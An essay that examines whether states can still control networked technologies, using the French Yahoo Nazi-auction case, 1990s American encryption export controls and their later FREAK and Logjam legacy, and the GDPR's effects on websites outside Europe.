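# Can national governments still steer globally networked technologies? The evidence

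## The claim that states have lost control of technology, and how to test it

Governments control technologies mostly through people and things within their reach. They license factories, inspect cargo, fine companies and sometimes arrest people. These methods work less well on technologies that run over global networks, because a user in one country can open a service that a firm in a second country runs on machines in a third, and because software can be copied across a border without a physical shipment to inspect. Since the mid-1990s, some writers have argued that states have lost their leverage over such technologies. Leverage here means a government's ability to make a firm, a person or another state do what it would not otherwise do with a technology. Other writers answer that governments have kept most of their leverage and that national borders still matter on the network. Both sides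 have good examples, which is partly why the dispute is hard to settle.

### Four versions of the claim

John Perry Barlow, a former Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the most sweeping version of this claim famous. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told governments that they had no sovereignty online, nor "any methods of enforcement we have true reason to fear". He was protesting against an American telecommunications act, signed the day before, that by his account made swearing online punishable by a $250,000 fine (*A Cyberspace Independence Declaration*, 1996, the email that carried the text). But Barlow conceded that people online would "continue to consent to your rule over our bodies". That leaves governments a means of enforcement, because everyone who posts, hosts or sells on the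 internet has a body somewhere, and companies have offices and bank accounts.

The lawyers David Johnson and David Post (1996) supplied the argument that the manifesto lacked. In *Law And Borders*, they held that territorial law works because we can normally infer from location who has power over an act, whom the act affects, who may legitimately make rules about it, and which rules apply to a person entering a place. They argued that we can infer none of these things on a network. Too many messages cross borders for any customs service to inspect, and a determined user can reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. If Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, then Singapore or Iraq may regulate American sites on the same ground. In their view, a state that wants to keep some material out must either cut itself off from the network or try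 to impose its will on all of it. Johnson and Post thought that attempts at border control would probably fail, at least where a country wanted a share of world trade, a qualification that people tend to forget.

In *The Retreat of the State*, a study of the whole world economy, the political economist Susan Strange (1996) argued that technology, finance and the merging of national markets had weakened the authority of all states. Some of that authority had passed to multinational firms and other private powers, and some to markets, where nobody exercises it. She warned that states' growing interference in their citizens' lives gives the impression that they have kept their power. A government can pass many laws about a technology and still have little say over what happens to it, so the number of laws doesn't show whether the government is in control.

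The political scientist Ian Bremmer has applied the argument to today's technology companies. In a 2021 *Foreign Affairs* article that he summarised in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he proposed that a handful of very large firms could make the state system that dates from 1648 "a thing of the past". But in *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), he recalled sketching three futures, including one in which states reassert control over a fragmented internet. *Is Big Tech its own country*, a reply in The Week, objected that governments can limit technology companies or break them up, and that no company has yet done that to a government. Apple had just removed a Koran app at the Chinese government's request.

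Barlow, Johnson and Post argued that the design of the network would put users and content beyond the control of any state, while Strange and Bremmer based their arguments on who holds power in the economy. Evidence against the first argument does not necessarily refute the second. If a court forces one company to comply, that shows the network does not protect companies from the state, but a much larger company might still be able to defy the same order.

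### The reply, and the Yahoo case

The law professor Jack Goldsmith began answering what he called the "regulation skeptics" in *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). *Who Controls the Internet?* (Goldsmith and Wu, 2006) gives a fuller reply, arguing through a series of cases, beginning with a French one, that governments have repeatedly reasserted themselves over the network. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007), a generally admiring review by another law professor, describes the book's central lesson as being that physical coercion by governments still matters far more than anyone had expected.

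In February 2000 Marc Knobel, a Paris researcher who tracked neo-Nazi groups, searched Yahoo's American auction site for "nazi" and found 800 items for sale (Le Menestrel, Hunter and de Bettignies, 2001, *Internet e-ethics in Confrontation with an Activists' Agenda*). French law forbids the display of such objects. Two French associations, LICRA and the Union of Jewish French Students, sued, and on 22 May Judge Jean-Jacques Gomez ordered Yahoo to make it impossible to reach the Nazi auctions, or pages that defended Nazism or denied its crimes, through yahoo.com. Yahoo's French subsidiary had to warn its users about what they might find through the American site.

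Yahoo answered that the French court had no jurisdiction over an American site with American servers, and that the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution barred enforcement in the United States. It also said compliance was technically impossible because it could not tell which visitors were French, so it could hide the auctions from France only by removing them for everyone. Jerry Yang, the company's co-founder, told a French newspaper that filtering content by a visitor's nationality was a "very naïve" idea.

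Gomez appointed three experts to check: Vinton Cerf, one of the founders of the internet, Ben Laurie and François Wallon. The *Interim Court Order* (County Court of Paris, 2000) reproduces their reasoning. Every packet of data carries the sender's IP address, a number that identifies the connection. Internet authorities assign these addresses in blocks to access providers, so anyone with the right database can trace an address to its provider and then to a country. The French providers' association reported that 20.57% of connections used addresses that could not be recognised as French, and a survey found that its members served 87% of people connecting from home. Multiplying the remaining 79.43% by 87% gives 69%, and the experts estimated that a website could identify roughly 70% of French users as French.

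The remaining visitors were harder to locate. AOL's French subscribers seemed to be in Virginia because AOL used an American network, and company networks and anonymising services hid the locations of others. The experts suggested asking visitors with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality, which the site could require whenever someone searched for "Nazi". Laurie and Wallon thought that address checks and declarations together would catch close to 90%. Cerf disagreed with asking for nationality because people can lie and many would consider the question an invasion of privacy.

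Yahoo's own conduct seems to have undermined its case. It already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it was identifying those visitors, which it had called impossible. It also refused auctions of human organs, drugs and live animals. On 20 November 2000 Gomez gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,300) for each day of delay.

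Laurie later called the filtering solution "half-assed and trivially avoidable", and for an experienced user he was right. Johnson and Post had made the same point about determined users in 1996 and concluded that control would fail. Goldsmith, in *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, a column for the *Financial Times*, accepted that no border control is perfect but argued that none needs to be. Most people do not go to the trouble of getting around it. The technology also improved quickly. By 2006, as Kerr reports from the book, the best commercial services could identify a user's country with 99% accuracy, although a determined user could still get around them.

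Yahoo never appealed in France. Instead of answering the order with a filter, in January 2001 it banned items that promote or glorify hate groups from its auctions worldwide, as the Christian Science Monitor reported in *National boundaries*, and began to screen listings with software. A spokeswoman told King (2001), in *Nazi Items Remain at Yahoo! Auctions*, that the number of questionable items removed was "in the low thousands". Two days after the ban took effect, more than 330 Nazi-related items were still on sale, including coins, stamps and copies of *Mein Kampf*. Meanwhile, Yahoo had asked an American court to declare the French orders unenforceable, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California did so in *Yahoo!, Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2001). The Ninth Circuit threw out that judgment on procedural grounds a little over four years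 later, in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme et l'Antisemitisme* (2006), and noted that France had not collected any penalties for delay by then.

### Where leverage comes from

Goldsmith and Wu, in Kerr's summary, say Yahoo acted because France might seize its assets there. That is doubtful, because Le Menestrel and colleagues, who interviewed the company's lawyer, write that Yahoo Inc. had no assets in France to seize, and Gomez had ruled that nobody could collect the parent's penalties from the French subsidiary. They describe commercial damage to a global brand. As the lawyer put it, people "just kept seeing 'Yahoo!-Nazi'". The case is still evidence of French leverage, but that leverage probably came more from Yahoo's wish to do business in Europe than from the threat of seizure.

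Market access is the first of three sources of leverage that a state can have over a networked technology, and it comes from a firm's desire to keep selling in the country. Goldsmith noted that a company that finds local rules oppressive can change its local behaviour or leave. The threat's strength depends on what the company would lose by leaving. Le Menestrel and colleagues remark that Yahoo would hardly have felt the same urgency if an Afghan court under the Taliban had ordered it to delete pictures of unveiled women. When the market is large enough, a firm may find it cheaper to follow the local rule everywhere, as many firms do with EU rules (the "Brussels effect").

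A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain or network that few suppliers control and that users cannot quickly replace. The internet's master directory of names and numbers is one. In 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had managed it under an American defence contract since 1977, asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional root servers to treat his own machine as the authoritative one, and all eight did. According to Kerr, the White House official Ira Magaziner threatened to sue unless Postel reversed this immediately, and the matter ended there. A state that controls a chokepoint can exert power over people who never enter its territory or sell anything there, which is the core of what political scientists call weaponized interdependence.

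The remaining source of control, and the oldest, is the people, assets and intermediaries on the state's own soil. An intermediary is a business that others must pass through, such as an internet provider, a search engine or a card company. Goldsmith granted that France could do nothing directly against a foreign website with no presence in the country, but it could give orders to French users, providers and banks. The history of Sealand, an abandoned concrete tower in the North Sea, suggests that this kind of leverage can be effective. In 1999 its owners offered it as a haven for data that governments wanted to regulate, and the venture failed in part because other companies would not cooperate with businesses operating there.

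### Four measures

"Did the rule work?" has at least four answers, and they often disagree.

- *Compliance*: did those whom the rule addresses do what it demanded?
- *Effect*: did the outcome that the rule was meant to produce come about, compared with what would have happened without it?
- *Reach*: did behaviour change outside the territory of the government that made the rule?
- *Durability*: did the result last once others evaded the rule, found substitutes, retaliated or lobbied?

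The European Union counts as a government for these purposes, since it makes law for its members and enforces it.

The Yahoo order had mixed results on compliance, reach, durability and effect. Compliance was partial. The French subsidiary did most of what Gomez asked, while the parent removed most of the offending auctions, kept some, and left Holocaust-denial sites findable through its search. The order's reach was greater than the court had sought, since Gomez wanted the goods hidden from France and Yahoo withdrew them from everyone. The result was also fairly durable. In 2006 the two associations told the American judges that they would not pursue penalties as long as Yahoo kept to its current level of compliance. The order was weakest on effect. If the aim was to keep Nazi goods out of French view, Yahoo was the smaller part of the problem. In February 2000 a French magazine had counted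 nearly 500 such items on Yahoo and over 3,500 on eBay, whose policy that month still allowed relics at least 50 years old, which included everything made under the Third Reich.

According to Kerr, compliance and effect can easily differ because the compliance a rule needs depends on its purpose. Copyright law can work with modest compliance, because publishers need only sell enough copies to make publishing worthwhile, but a censorship system fails if millions of people get round it. A filter that stops 90% of visitors would work very well for copyright, poorly for censorship, and hardly at all for keeping a secret, where one leak is enough. Kerr also argues that the success of an online rule can be measured accurately only in the near term, because each side keeps changing its tools. Researchers therefore need to assess durability separately, years later where possible.

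### What would have happened anyway

Yahoo always denied that the French orders caused its ban. A spokesman told the BBC that the company simply did not want to profit from items that glorified hatred. Yahoo had a motive to say so, because it was arguing in an American court that France could not dictate to it, and an outside consultant told CBS News that the ban looked like "a pre-emptive strike". But the denial could be true. eBay had restricted hate material in February 2000 after a New York pressure group complained, with no court order. Amazon and Barnes & Noble had stopped selling *Mein Kampf* to German customers in 1999, after the Simon Wiesenthal Center alerted the German justice ministry. American campaigners were already pressing Yahoo too, and perhaps it would have followed eBay within a year or so. The ban came about six weeks after the final order, following months of flat refusal,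 which suggests to me that the court at least hastened it and made it stricter. But one company's history is not enough to separate the court's effect from that of the activists and the press coverage.

A fair test of a rule compares what happened after it with what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so an evaluator has to estimate it from similar firms that the rule did not cover or from the trend before the rule began. Without such a baseline, the same facts can support either side. Goldsmith and Wu count music file-sharing as a win for the law because lawsuits badly damaged the main services and paid downloads took off. Kerr counts it as a defeat because use of the file-sharing networks remained very high.

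Kerr deliberately matches the nine examples in Goldsmith and Wu's book of states enforcing their law online with nine of states failing to. His examples include spam, at about two-thirds of all email, some $6 billion a year in illegal online gambling by Americans, and the "Love Bug" virus, whose Filipino creator never faced charges because his country had no law against it. He suspects that Goldsmith and Wu chose their cases carefully, since several involve companies, which are easier to find and fine than individuals.

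People usually remember failures of state control better than successes, because a virus that does billions of dollars of damage makes the front page, while a successful rule mostly prevents things from happening. For example, before Knobel's campaign began, LICRA had complained to Yahoo about Nazi sites in its French search results. Yahoo's lawyer contacted the firm that supplied the results and had the sites that were illegal in France removed. Nobody sued, and the episode is recorded in a footnote.

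## American export controls on encryption

American export controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad for some years. The officials who ran them wanted that delay and had never expected to stop encryption for good. Histories usually describe the effort as a defeat, and the government did give up most of the controls in January 2000, after resisting for most of a decade. The historian Foley (2019) argues in *Regulating Contested Reality* that the regulations mostly gave way to public opinion and new technology.

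### Key lengths and the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long number, can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number. If the cipher has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a computer that tries a billion a second gets through them in about 18 minutes. At the same speed, a 56-bit key takes up to 2.3 years, and a 128-bit key takes about 10^22 years, hundreds of billions of times the age of the universe.

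These figures apply to ciphers in which both sides share one secret key. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on such a key over an insecure line, needs much longer keys for the same protection. A public key of about 650 bits is roughly as strong as a 64-bit shared key.

After the Second World War, almost all users of serious encryption were soldiers, diplomats or spies, and American law listed it as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The rules covered software and technical data as well as machines. Inside the United States, anyone could make, buy or use encryption of any strength. In 1992 the NSA and the software industry agreed on faster export approval for mass-market programs that used one of two approved ciphers with keys of at most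 40 bits, and exchanged those keys using public keys of at most 512 bits. Banks could buy stronger products, and foreign subsidiaries of American companies could usually get a licence for them.

*Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, concluded that the controls had two purposes, based on a committee of experts' talks with senior officials. One was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world, though senior intelligence officials accepted that in the long run they would be able to read less and less. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies developed, since any company that wanted to export had to ask permission. The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

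The limit soon looked very low. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, took up a public challenge to decrypt an order form, with a fictitious name and address, that had been sent to Netscape's online shop in "secure" mode. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the 40-bit key in eight days, after searching a little more than half of the possible values. The following January an MIT undergraduate did the same in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second. A year after that, breaking a 40-bit key took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001). In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the group that Barlow had co-founded, showed that it could break a 56-bit key for less than $250,000.

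40-bit encryption did not stop the NSA from reading a particular message, but it could still hinder the agency's daily work. *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (Diffie and Landau, 2002) explains that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had been weakly encrypted, that sorting would have become very difficult. The agency therefore gained most from the controls if people abroad went on using no encryption at all.

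### An export rule that changed the home market

Some companies sold a strong version of each product at home and a weak one abroad, but many sold only the weak one. American information technology companies made about half of their sales to foreign customers, and a second version added marketing, manufacturing and support costs for years. Diffie and Landau add that selling a stronger version at home made foreign customers aware that they were getting less than the best.

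Netscape offered two versions of its browser. The boxed version, sold in the United States and Canada, used 128-bit keys by default. Netscape kept the downloadable version within the export limit because anyone abroad could get it, but most Americans also used that version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace with a stronger one if they knew about it and took the trouble. Some companies did more than the law required. One told the committee that it had removed every cryptographic feature from a product, including password and identity checks that it could have exported without much difficulty.

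Rules on exports thus determined what Americans used, a kind of Brussels effect turned inward. The government intended this. In the 1970s the NSA had tried and failed to get legal control over academic research on encryption, and officials in later administrations doubted that Congress would ever restrict encryption at home. Export licences gave the government some influence over the domestic market without a new law. The controls worked well as leverage over companies, because large firms had contracts and reputations to lose and mostly obeyed.

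### PGP, Clipper and the spare key

Individuals were harder to control. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export limit. He had hurried to finish it because Senator Joe Biden had added language to a bill saying the government should be able to recover the plain text of messages. Zimmermann said he would share the program only with other Americans, but copies soon spread around the world. In 1993 US Customs opened a formal investigation that could have led to a federal prosecution for exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in 1996 without giving a reason.

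Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, suspect that a book played a part in this. MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code (the program as its author writes it) in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not dispute that the First Amendment protects books. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, used the same loophole commercially. It arranged for a Swiss firm to write a new version from the published book, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name.

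Meanwhile, the government was working on a different approach that would let people have strong encryption while it kept a spare key. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, later explained why the agency could not simply build faster computers. In *Testimony House Committee on the Judiciary Hearing on H R 3011* (Crowell, 1996), he estimated that a machine would need 100 quadrillion years to find the key to one PGP message, and would then have to start again on the next.

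In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone for the mass market. The White House responded in April 1993 by proposing that such phones use the Clipper chip, which ran a secret 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow, and police with a court order could combine the halves. The government adopted Clipper as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it had received were hostile, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). That spring Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption but block government access. Few people outside government bought the chip.

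The administration then offered to let companies export stronger encryption products if private firms held the spare keys, an arrangement with the friendlier name "key recovery".

| Date | What companies could export easily | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Keys up to 40 bits | One of two approved ciphers |
| December 1996 | Keys up to 56 bits | A promise to build in key recovery within two years, with licences renewed every six months |
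| December 1996 | Keys of any length | Key recovery already in the product |
| September 1998 (announced) | Keys up to 56 bits | A single government review, no key recovery |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length | A single government review |

Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and more than fifty eventually joined. Some seem to have joined mainly to get the licences. A year later Jim Bidzos, president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* that the plan was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

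Key recovery, the spare-key system, also needed other countries to adopt it, because foreign customers were unlikely to buy a product that American police could open if a rival sold one that they could not. In 1997 the OECD, a group of rich democracies, declined to endorse the idea, and the European Commission opposed it. By the end of 1998 the administration had stopped asking for key recovery in 56-bit products.

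### The courts

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a type of function that was legal to export into an encryption program, which was not. When the government said he needed a licence to publish it, he sued with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The government had just moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, so Bernstein challenged the new rules too and won again in 1997. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that ruling in May 1999.

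Other judges sided with the government. Philip Karn asked to export a disk of source code already printed in a well-known textbook. The State Department allowed the book to be exported but classed the disk as a defence article, and a judge in Washington dismissed his complaint in 1996. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs he used in teaching, lost in a federal court in Ohio in July 1998. An appeals court ruled in his favour in April 2000, holding that source code is protected speech, but the rules had already changed by then.

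No ruling settled the question. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear Bernstein's case, but the rehearing never took place because the government argued that the new rules had made the case moot. According to Diffie and Landau, the government was delighted, because it had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code altogether.

### Foreign products and the industry lobby

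The companies mainly argued that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products, against 133 American ones. That October Stephen Walker, the head of a security company, told a House subcommittee that the controls did not keep good encryption from foreigners and only penalised American firms (Walker (1993), in *Testimony by Stephen T. Walker*). In 1997 his company's running survey found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. By June 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found more than 800 from 35 countries.

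The product counts grew quickly, but they are weak evidence of how well the controls were working. The 1999 survey confirmed only 167 products as using strong encryption. When the National Research Council's committee reviewed the survey in 1996, Walker's company had brochures for more than 800 products but working copies of fewer than a tenth. The committee read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found elementary mistakes. One British program accepted a key one character long, and an Israeli one had a master password that the vendor supplied. The committee had no reason to think that comparable American security programs were any better. However, nearly all the foreign products were separate programs that a user had to find, install and learn. A government study in 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. Crowell told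 Congress that encryption was "widely available" but "not widely used".

Industry lobbying grew as the internet did. Microsoft worked through trade associations and supported civil liberties groups that wanted the same result. In March 1998 more than a hundred companies and organisations, including Microsoft, America Online and the National Rifle Association, formed a coalition against the controls. That year the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, projected that the policy would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002, including losses from slower growth in industries that used encryption but did not make it. A bill to free exports, the SAFE Act, attracted more than 250 sponsors in the House of Representatives. In 1999 all five committees with jurisdiction over the bill approved versions of it, though two of these would have increased the president's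 authority.

The White House gave in on 16 September 1999, before the House could vote, and the new rules appeared on 14 January 2000. After one government review, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to all but seven countries, which Washington accused of sponsoring terrorism. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. Companies could also sell non-retail products, such as equipment for protecting large communications networks, to foreign companies, but they still needed a licence to sell them to foreign governments. The NSA's main targets are other countries' national communications systems, so the government had kept the controls that mattered most to it. Diffie and Landau call this a "clever compromise". The White House also kept the power to change the rules again, which a law would have taken away.

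### Why the government gave way

Four explanations have been proposed for why the United States relaxed its export rules in 2000: code that anyone could copy, foreign competition, the courts and the commercial interests of American companies. The best attempt to separate them is *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, for which Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from government, industry and campaign groups in 2021. The interviews were about the end of key escrow and covered events only up to around the end of 1997, so the findings bear only indirectly on the 2000 rules. Some interviewees also had reputations to defend, but most gave similar answers.

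Freely copied encryption code seems to have influenced policy less than its fame suggests. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, remembered PGP as "background noise", and Dorothy Denning, an academic who advised the FBI, thought it had "no impact at all" on the policy. PGP was too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer until 1994, said the agency would have been happy if only companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue wrote encryption software, because small firms made mistakes that it could exploit. By the late 1990s freely available code had become a bigger problem for the government, because businesses had begun to use open-source operating systems to which foreign programmers could add encryption. Diffie and Landau count this among the main reasons for the government's retreat, and note that many people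 who published code simply ignored the licensing rules. Published AI models are as hard to recall as published code.

Witnesses disagree about how much the court cases influenced the policy change. McConnell said that nobody mentioned them as relevant in the policy papers that went up to the president, while Richard George, a technical director at the NSA, thought they were the main cause. The 2000 rules offer one way to reconcile these accounts. They exempted published source code, which was exactly what Bernstein had sued for and was missing from an earlier draft. The court cases may well explain that clause, but not why Microsoft could suddenly export Windows with 128-bit keys, since no judge had ordered anything of the kind.

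Commercial interest explains that better, and Jarvis and Martin consider it the decisive cause. Foreign competition mattered mostly as part of the companies' argument. In 1996 the National Research Council found that foreign vendors were not yet filling the gap American firms had left. Two years later an advisory panel to the president reported that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies were benefiting, and that American firms were pairing their own programs with foreign encryption. But few people in government checked how large the losses were. Baker recalled that "nobody looked too closely" and said that nobody relies on the NSA for market studies.

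Timing also favoured loosening the controls. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with decent security, which the export rules discouraged companies from making. In 1998 Washington had persuaded 32 other countries to agree on a common 64-bit threshold for mass-market products, but revelations about Echelon, an American-led interception network, then turned European governments towards protecting themselves from American spying.

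This case fits Strange's and Bremmer's theories, which attribute states' loss of control to the power of companies, better than Barlow's, which attributes it to the network itself. In 1999 the government could still make Microsoft and Netscape do what it wanted, but doing so had become too politically damaging because those companies mattered far more to the American economy than they had in 1992.

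### Whether the delay was worth it

Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the policy lasted fifty years and "succeeded for forty of those years" in preventing the widespread use of encryption. That probably gives the policy too much credit, because for most of the period few people outside governments wanted encryption. Foley argues that before the 1970s there were effectively no controls because nobody needed any. The controls were not seriously tested until the late 1980s and the 1990s, when computers began to communicate with one another and businesses started asking for security.

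The most careful assessment of the controls' effect up to 1996 comes from a National Research Council committee, which concluded that year that they had a "nontrivial impact in retarding the use of cryptography worldwide". The committee reasoned that the controls had clearly held back exports of American products, that American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and that few foreign firms offered anything comparable. But it also found that Americans used little encryption, even though they could legally buy whatever they liked. It attributed the low use to a mix of the controls and people's lack of interest in security, and could not say how much each contributed.

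Lack of interest seems to have been a large part of why encryption spread slowly, since its use did not soar after 2000, once the controls were gone. Web shops and banks adopted it widely, but Diffie and Landau's longer paper, drafted in August 2000 and revised in 2005, still describes the protected share of the world's communications as "minuscule". Apple and Google announced encryption by default on their phones only in 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA had frightened their customers. The controls probably kept encryption weak for about five years, from 1995 to 2000, in products where people already wanted it, such as browsers and business software. Elsewhere they probably made little difference.

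Even this modest delay was useful to an intelligence agency. The controls did nothing about major powers, which had their own ciphers, or careful terrorists, who could download PGP. They worked on most ordinary traffic, which people were not trying very hard to protect. Kerr's point about purposes applies here, because controls with many leaks can still serve an agency that collects in bulk, but not one that must read a particular enemy's messages. The delay also gave the NSA time to find other methods. By 2010, according to a British document that Snowden leaked, the agency had spent a decade on an "aggressive, multi-pronged effort" to break common internet encryption. Jarvis and Martin think the agency may have turned to covert methods because it had lost the public argument. Governments have also kept making open demands, as when Britain ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted data.

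The cost in lost sales is uncertain because the figures are projections made during the lobbying. The harm to security is easier to document. Americans who downloaded Netscape's browser had weaker protection than the law allowed them, and so did American companies' communications with foreign partners. A multinational told the National Research Council's committee that someone had broken into its office in China and apparently copied its computer files. The export rules had made it difficult to encrypt those files because a Chinese company owned the site.

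Some of the damage surfaced much later, in March 2015, when researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two first agree on which cipher to use. An attacker between them could alter the browser's opening message to request the old export-grade encryption. Many servers still supported it and replied with a 512-bit key, which vulnerable browsers accepted although they had never asked for one. By 2015 an attacker could crack such a key in hours, then steal passwords and other private data. The flaw affected Apple and Android devices and at least hundreds of thousands of websites. Two months later researchers found Logjam, an attack that used a different weakness to downgrade connections to export-grade keys.

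Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a report from the think tank New America, call both flaws a direct result of splitting encryption into domestic and export grades. They are right about the origin, since nobody would have written a 512-bit mode into this software without the rule. But software makers and website operators share the blame, because they had fifteen years to remove that mode and no legal reason to keep it. Kehl and colleagues report no thefts traced to either flaw, so the harm may have been small. But the officials who chose the 512-bit limit in 1992 were trying to gain a few years for American intelligence, and they could not have known that the weak code would still be running on American phones in 2015.

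## The GDPR outside Europe

American officials wrote their encryption rules with foreign buyers in mind, but the rules also weakened the software Americans used at home. EU lawmakers wrote the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to protect people in Europe, and people expected it to affect other countries too. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and governs almost any use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Many writers credit it with raising privacy standards around the world, and it is the usual example of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU.

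The evidence suggests that websites now give Europeans noticeably better protection than they give other visitors, and that only a little of this protection has spread beyond Europe. Regulators have so far achieved very little against an American company with no office, staff or money in Europe.

### Whom the law binds

Under Article 3, a company must follow the GDPR if it meets either of two tests. The first covers companies established in the EU, even when their customers live elsewhere, so a Spanish online shop owes a buyer in Chile the same duties as a buyer in Madrid. The second covers companies with no European presence if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Citizenship doesn't matter, so the law protects an American tourist browsing in Rome, but usually not an Italian who lives in Texas and uses American websites.

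Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that regulators decide case by case whether the GDPR covers a foreign website. They look for signs that the company is aiming at Europeans, such as the site's language, the currency it accepts and its marketing. A site is not covered just because a European can open it. This partly meets Johnson and Post's old objection that every state could claim power over every website, but it leaves many companies unsure whether the law covers them.

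The reach was new. Under the previous law, a directive from 1995, a foreign company had to use equipment located in the EU before European rules applied to it. The maximum fine then varied by country from €12,000 to €600,000. Under the GDPR it is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a firm with sales of €100 billion could owe up to €4 billion. Foreign companies that the law covers must also appoint a representative in the EU. (The EU's later AI Act has a similar reach.)

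Most research on the GDPR's effects concerns online tracking, because outsiders can measure it. A typical web page loads pieces from other companies' servers, such as adverts, visitor counters and video players. Each request gives the other company the visitor's IP address, and many of these companies reply with a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later on other sites. The GDPR can make the website jointly responsible for what these companies do with the data. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires a site to get consent before placing cookies it does not strictly need. Together, the two laws account for the consent banners that Europeans see every day.

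### Five conditions for the Brussels effect

The law professor Anu Bradford, who named the Brussels effect in 2012, set out five conditions that must hold before the EU can regulate the world by regulating its own market. Frankenreiter lists them in *Cost-Based California Effects*, and the GDPR clearly meets three.

- *Market size.* Firms must want European customers too much to leave. The EU has nearly 450 million inhabitants, so this holds for most large consumer services.
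- *Regulatory capacity.* The EU must be able to write detailed rules and enforce them. It can do so on its own territory, but abroad it mostly cannot.
- *Stringent standards.* The EU rule must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. European law demands consent before tracking begins, whereas California lets companies track people until they object.
- *Inelastic targets.* The people or things that the rule covers must not be able to move away to escape it. The GDPR follows the user's location, and a company cannot take its European users somewhere else.
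- *Nondivisibility.* Firms must find it impossible or too expensive to run one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

The last condition is the doubtful one. The usual example of such spillovers is the car industry, which supposedly built all its American cars to California's emission standards because a separate Californian model would have cost more. A website can treat visitors differently by location much more cheaply, since it only has to look up where a connection comes from, as the experts in the Yahoo case pointed out.

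### What changed for people outside Europe

Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. They used a public archive whose computers load each site's home page about twice a month and record every outside server the page contacts. The average site contacted 15.6 outside domains, 6.7 of which set a cookie. They sorted the sites by where the owner was based and whether the site served Europeans, which they judged from its web address, language and traffic rankings. For each group, they fitted one trend line up to 25 May 2018 and another from that date on, and measured the jump between the two.

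| Site's owner | Site's audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| In the EU | Outside the EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Outside the EU | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Outside the EU | Outside the EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The bottom row is the evidence for a Brussels effect. These 68,567 sites, about 62% of the sample, had no legal duty to change anything, yet they cut their links to outside companies when the law took effect. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some firms save money by running one version of their site, others expect their own governments to pass similar laws, and others want to be ready to sell to Europeans later. Caution may be another motive, because a site classed as serving non-Europeans may still have had some European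 visitors, and its owner may have feared that the law applied.

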